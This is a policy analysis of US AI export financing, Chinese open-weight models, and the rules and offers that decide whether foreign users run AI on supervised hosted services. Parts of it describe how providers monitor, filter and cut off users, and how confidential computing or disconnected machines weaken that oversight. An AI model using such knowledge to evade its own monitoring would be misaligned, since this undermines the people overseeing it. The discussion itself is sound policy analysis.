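At the launch, EXIM (2026) promised "potentially billions" in financing. It also made the loans easier to get by letting exporters submit a simpler statement instead of certifying in detail how much of a product is American. The bank will also count some foreign parts when deciding how much to lend, which in its own example adds more than $80 million, or about a third.

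These sums are small for the AI industry. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that sent the Commerce Department detailed advice on the program, counts about $305 billion in lending authority over six years at EXIM and the government's development finance agency. Spread evenly, that is about $51 billion a year, or 8% of the roughly $650 billion that the largest American cloud companies expect to invest in AI in 2026. The two agencies also have to finance transport, energy and everything else they support from the same money. EXIM's leaders have suggested they may put all of its remaining $100 billion into energy and critical minerals.

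Borrowers also have to repay these loans, so the subsidy is much smaller than the amount lent. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion for a data center that lasts five years. Replacing the equipment costs $200 million a year, electricity and staff cost $70 million, and interest at 8% costs $80 million in the first year. If a government guarantee lowers the interest rate to 6%, the company saves $20 million, or about 6% of its costs. That saving would not close the gap between GPT-6.2 Sol and Muse Spark Open, which would take a discount of about 50%.

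Cheap credit matters more where private lenders won't lend. IFP argues that loan guarantees and political risk insurance can determine whether a deal goes ahead in such places. It wants the program to concentrate on contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and advises against subsidizing sales in Europe or the Gulf, where American companies are already strong. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) similarly worry that the government will approve deals the industry would have made anyway. The waste could be large, because American companies already account for more than half the value of investment in AI data centers outside the United States.

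### Selling a service instead of chips

Trump's order did not specify whether companies should sell chips to foreign customers or keep the chips and sell access to them. IFP recommended that the program explicitly include cloud services run by American companies, and ideally favor them. Its argument is partly commercial, since a cloud company can serve a new country from data centers it already has and add more as demand grows. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a very large data center in Kenya in May 2024, but by September 2025 construction had reportedly not begun, partly because there were too few customers.

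The rest of IFP's argument is close to the case for the controllable option. An American company that runs the machines can check who its customers are, keep basic records of how much computing they use, and cut them off. When American companies sell chips instead, IFP writes, they "surrender both visibility and control the moment hardware crosses borders". Cloud services are also "sticky" because the customer pays a subscription and comes to rely on the provider's platform and applications, all of which a Chinese competitor would have to replace. A customer who has bought only American chips can run Chinese software on them immediately.

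The records IFP has in mind would reveal little about misuse. They could expose a customer who is secretly training a large model for a Chinese company, but a customer who plans cyberattacks with an open model may use no more computing than one who uses it to answer customer complaints. Telling them apart requires monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. IFP also makes the security argument mainly about countries that are not close American allies, but people in allied countries misuse AI too.

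Safety is even less prominent in the government's aims. The Commerce Department wants the program to strengthen American technological leadership, increase exports and support jobs. The program's packages must include security measures, but these are meant to protect the AI systems themselves, and IAPS notes that applicants propose them. GPPi found no clear criteria for choosing the winners. Under the published conditions, a consortium could offer a hosted service with strict filters, or apparently an American open-weight model on the customer's own machines.

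Salesforce's package runs as a service on its own cloud. However, in late November the Commerce Department (2026) also announced a deal letting companies export tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to Qatar. How much supervision remains under such a deal depends on who runs the machines.

IFP proposes judging the program by measures such as how soon data centers open, how busy they are and whether customers renew their contracts. These are sensible tests of adoption and retention, but the program could pass all of them even if no provider ever stopped a dangerous user.

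### China's free weights

Chinese President Xi Jinping publicly committed his country's AI industry to open source and global diffusion in July 2026, the same week that Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Lambert, who has helped train American open models, knew of no earlier public statement on open-source AI by a senior Chinese leader. In his view, Chinese developers first published their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from California. He thinks officials now hope to do with AI what China did with cars and solar panels, spreading it first and profiting later, which would be penetration pricing on a national scale.

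The Chinese state's political support for open models is easier to document than its spending on them. IFP describes the Chinese competitors as well resourced and state-backed, but neither IFP nor Lambert gives a figure for state spending on open models. Low prices alone don't prove a large subsidy. Lambert writes that Chinese developers have raised far less capital than American ones and use it more efficiently, partly because catching up costs less than inventing something new. Moonshot reports an efficiency improvement of about 2.5 times from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.

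Giving away weights is also a cheap way to reach many countries. Once a model is trained, Moonshot pays almost nothing for another million users who run it elsewhere, whereas the American program has to arrange a loan or send a diplomat for each new deal. IFP says American officials spent a year on intensive talks before the 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, and could not do the same in dozens of countries at once.

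Users of a free model still need chips to run it on, and China makes relatively few. IFP cites estimates that Chinese factories made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, against roughly 11 million from American companies. Many foreign users of Chinese models will therefore run them on American chips, often through a hosting company. Chinese companies also sell complete machines with open models preinstalled, which customers keep on their own premises. Most buyers so far are in China, but Huawei and iFlytek advertise one such product to nearly 70 other countries. A ministry that buys one gives up some quality but gets a system that no foreign government can switch off remotely, as long as it has no backdoor.

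### Making the alternative more expensive

A government can also keep users on supervised services by raising the price of the alternatives. In the worked example from economic theory, a subsidy of 20 keeps 62.5% of users and costs 1,250 for every hundred. Making the uncontrolled option cost 20 more would keep the same share at no cost to taxpayers, but users would bear the cost instead. Of every hundred users, the 37.5 who still left would lose a total of 750, and the 50 who stayed only because of the higher price would lose 500. Their combined loss happens to equal the 1,250 cost of the subsidy.

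The Trump administration considered something like this in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, and had discussed similar ideas in 2025. According to Axios, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a license to deal with them. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared the effect on innovation blocked both plans.

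The Decoder's 2026 article *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarizing *New York Times* reporting, says that officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Technology companies objected, and the administration chose for now to focus on making American models more competitive. It still threatened action against companies that copy American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions would be "on the table" for large-scale covert distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

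A ban on doing business with Chinese developers would mostly remove their models from hosts, where someone can supervise their use. Large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3, so the ban would presumably stop American cloud companies from offering it. Anyone who already had the weights could still run the model without further dealings with Moonshot. The 2025 liability proposal looks better for supervision, because it would have given hosts a reason to test models and watch for misuse. But it too would have made hosted open models more expensive than the same models on a private machine.

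### Who wanted a ban

David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He said they were already a duopoly in AI model revenue. Jensen Huang of Nvidia circulated an open letter defending open weights and wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" and "enable sovereignty". Meta and Microsoft signed the letter, and OpenAI signed later.

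Anthropic did not sign the letter. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open models as protectionist and ineffective. He was more concerned with limiting chip exports to China, preventing distillation and testing all models more strictly, whether open or closed. He also disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided saying outright that he opposed a ban but told journalists that "having more models is a good thing".

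These public positions don't fit well with the *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Both accounts may be true, since restrictions can be much milder than a ban. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models.

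Forlini doubts that much of this is a matter of principle. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on Nvidia. A company like Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, wants those models to be cheap. The suspicion of self-interest is a problem for anyone who wants supervised AI for safety reasons, because the companies best placed to supply it would also profit from restricting the alternatives.

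### The rule on remote access to chips

The administration did act on chips. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Sending advanced AI chips to Chinese companies already required a license, but those companies could rent time on the same chips in other countries. The new rule requires a license to export chips to any data center that will sell significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries on an American restricted list. Data centers already selling such access have 90 days to get a license to continue. The rule exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

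The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive for 11 days that month and then faced questions in Congress, partly about export controls, according to Betz's *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (2026).

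The rule should make it more expensive for Chinese developers to train their next models, but it can't affect weights that people have already downloaded. It could also reduce supervision in the short run, because if Moonshot can't rent enough chips to serve everyone, some customers will use Kimi through other hosts or on their own machines.

Another part of the rule does more for hosted AI, although the government says its purpose is to prevent smuggling. Chip exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a license, unless the chips are going to a company headquartered in the United States that meets certain reporting requirements. A Brazilian company therefore needs U.S. approval to buy advanced chips, while an American cloud company that meets the requirements can install them in Brazil and rent them out without a license. This favors the service that IFP recommends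 without any government loans. But Brazil and Indonesia are also on IFP's list of countries to court, and the rule gives them a new reason to worry about American control.

### Funding American open models

If Chinese open models are the problem, the US government could pay for better American ones. American buyers had few strong domestic open models to choose from in July, though Meta has since released Muse Spark Open. Lambert wants American companies to build the best models so that the United States can influence how the technology develops. He also likes that other businesses can adapt open models to specialized work.

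If Mozilla is right that poor tools limit the use of open models more than a lack of money does, paying for software that makes them easier to deploy would increase their use more than paying for another model. Either grant would also help people who want to run a model without being monitored. An American open model may have fewer hidden flaws than a Chinese one and be trained to refuse more requests, but its developer can't withdraw it after release either.

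Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, objects to open models on different grounds, although Lambert describes him as personally supportive of them. Ball calls them "inherently decelerationist" because good open models limit what closed labs can charge, which leaves the labs less profit to invest in the next model. Investors then expect less from the labs and provide less money for data centers.

Lambert accepts this reasoning but welcomes the result, because slower progress gives society more time to deal with new dangers. The slowdown could help or hurt someone who relies on hosted models to keep users under supervision. Closed labs would have less money to maintain the quality lead that keeps many of their customers, but open models would have less to copy.

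### Testing every model

Amodei's preferred policy, stricter testing for all models, would avoid giving open models an advantage if it applied equally to open and closed models. The framework the White House adopted in the summer covers only closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can voluntarily submit them for government review before release, and that nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are out. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought this could help Chinese open-source companies. A month's delay for review would use up about a quarter of closed models' estimated four-month lead.

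The US government can't make a company in Beijing submit a model for testing, but it could forbid American hosts and businesses from using models that haven't passed. That would cover most commercial use but not private copies. Timing matters more for open models because they can't be recalled if a test comes after publication. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's hacking ability and found it significantly below that of other leading models, so the delay probably did little harm in that case.

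Lambert also wants governments to build up independent testing quickly, on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up Covid vaccines. He thinks it is safest if the best models are available only under control for several months before similar open ones appear. But he expects open models to reach every dangerous level of ability eventually, regardless of the law, and fears that strict rules would lead people to think they no longer need to prepare.

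| Route | Who pays | Effect on hosted use | Effect on downloaded models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Export loans and diplomacy** | Taxpayers | Makes some American services easier to buy abroad | Little |
| **Ban on dealing with Chinese developers** | Their customers | Removes many hosted Chinese models | Existing copies keep working |
| **Remote-access rule** | Chinese developers and foreign data centers | Favors American cloud companies in five countries | May delay future models |
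| **Funding American open models** | Taxpayers | Gives hosts better models to sell | Improves them |
| **Testing all models** | Developers and testers | Delays release, and may catch dangers first | Could delay American models, but not foreign ones |

### Dependence and concentrated power

IFP writes that most countries want American technology without depending on America. But it recommends cloud services partly because they tie an American company's success to its customers' "long-term dependence on American infrastructure", and it advises officials not to talk about American "dominance" abroad. Foreign governments can read both recommendations, just as Chinese officials could hear the remark about addiction that accompanied the H20. IFP itself warns that countries may buy American AI but keep it out of critical operations if they think Washington could use it against them.

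GPPi expects any US administration to use access to advanced AI to both reward and pressure other countries while American companies are ahead. It suggests that Washington might let a country have restricted technology only if that country also buys American products for everything else. The control that lets a provider cut off a terrorist also lets it cut off an ally during a trade dispute, and the better a subsidy works, the more people that decision affects. Customers for American nuclear fuel faced similar risks, and some built their own fuel plants.

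Subsidies could also concentrate power in a few companies. Lambert argues that any single company is very likely to have trouble controlling such an important technology safely, and that open models let more people influence what happens. Stan mentions reports that the government may soon name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as "national champions". If it then subsidized their services as the safe choice, it would give public money to some of the companies that critics already consider too powerful.

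This objection applies even if everyone behaves well today. A country that moves its hospitals, courts and schools onto one foreign service has to trust whoever runs that company and its country's government ten years from now. Open weights create the opposite danger, since nobody can stop a user who turns out to be dangerous. How to weigh the two depends on how much harm one user could do with a model, and people disagree about this as much as they disagree about trusting Washington. Lambert thinks even Mythos would have done relatively minor damage if Anthropic had published its weights in July 2026, but he doesn't expect that to be true of much stronger models.

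### What would reassure buyers

IFP suggests several ways to make American services more acceptable to foreign governments. One is to put the data center in the customer's own country, where local law applies to the data. This would be new for most countries, since only 33 had any public cloud computing for AI in mid-2025. The American provider would keep most of its control, because its staff could still run the machines, monitor use and refuse requests. But the customer would get little protection from a cutoff. A data center in São Paulo would not have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026, because the order applied to Anthropic wherever its customers were. A local government could seize the data center, but it would then have the chips without the company's help or its next model.

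*Confidential computing* protects data even while a chip is working on it, so the company running the machine can't read it. IFP points out that the company can still control how much computing each customer gets and monitor overall use. It can therefore detect and cut off a customer who uses far more than expected, but it can't tell when a customer is asking for help with a virus.

A provider might recover some of this supervision by putting an automatic filter inside the protected area, where it could refuse dangerous requests without showing them to anyone. Investigators would still lose a lot of information. Anthropic uncovered the distillation campaigns by comparing requests from many accounts, which it could not have done if it had seen only the refusals. Confidential computing therefore weakens supervision more than a local data center does, particularly the investigations that can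 catch careful offenders.

IFP also proposes giving buyers tools to test American models for themselves, including closed models whose weights they can't see. Buyers could check that a model is secure, obeys local rules and is the same version they tested before, without the provider giving anything up. But passing every test wouldn't guarantee that a model stays available.

For customers with modest or uncertain demand, IFP suggests selling small machines with AI already installed, some of which could run with no outside connection. This proposal would do the most for a nervous buyer, though IFP makes it for a different reason. The machines resemble those that Huawei and iFlytek advertise. An American company that sold a disconnected machine could not see how customers used it or switch it off, much as Google cannot with the disconnected version of Gemini.

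| Offer to the buyer | What the provider can still do | Protection from a foreign cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Local data center** | See, limit and stop use | Little |
| **Confidential computing** | Check identity, measure use and stop it | None |
| **Independent testing** | See, limit and stop use | None |
| **Disconnected machine** | Choose whom to sell to | Strong, until the buyer needs a new model |

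The only offer that ends the buyer's dependence also gives up control. Letting someone local do the supervising would partly solve this problem. GPPi explains that the export program can make an exception for a foreign "national champion", so the French developer Mistral, for example, could supply the model in a package for France. A French company would then keep the logs and decide whom to cut off, under French law. That could satisfy someone whose only concern is that an accountable party can stop dangerous use, though Mistral would need good safeguards and the package would probably still depend on American chips. A US government that wants to make those decisions itself would find the arrangement much less attractive, and GPPi says that Washington would grant such exceptions case by case and only for the champion's home country.
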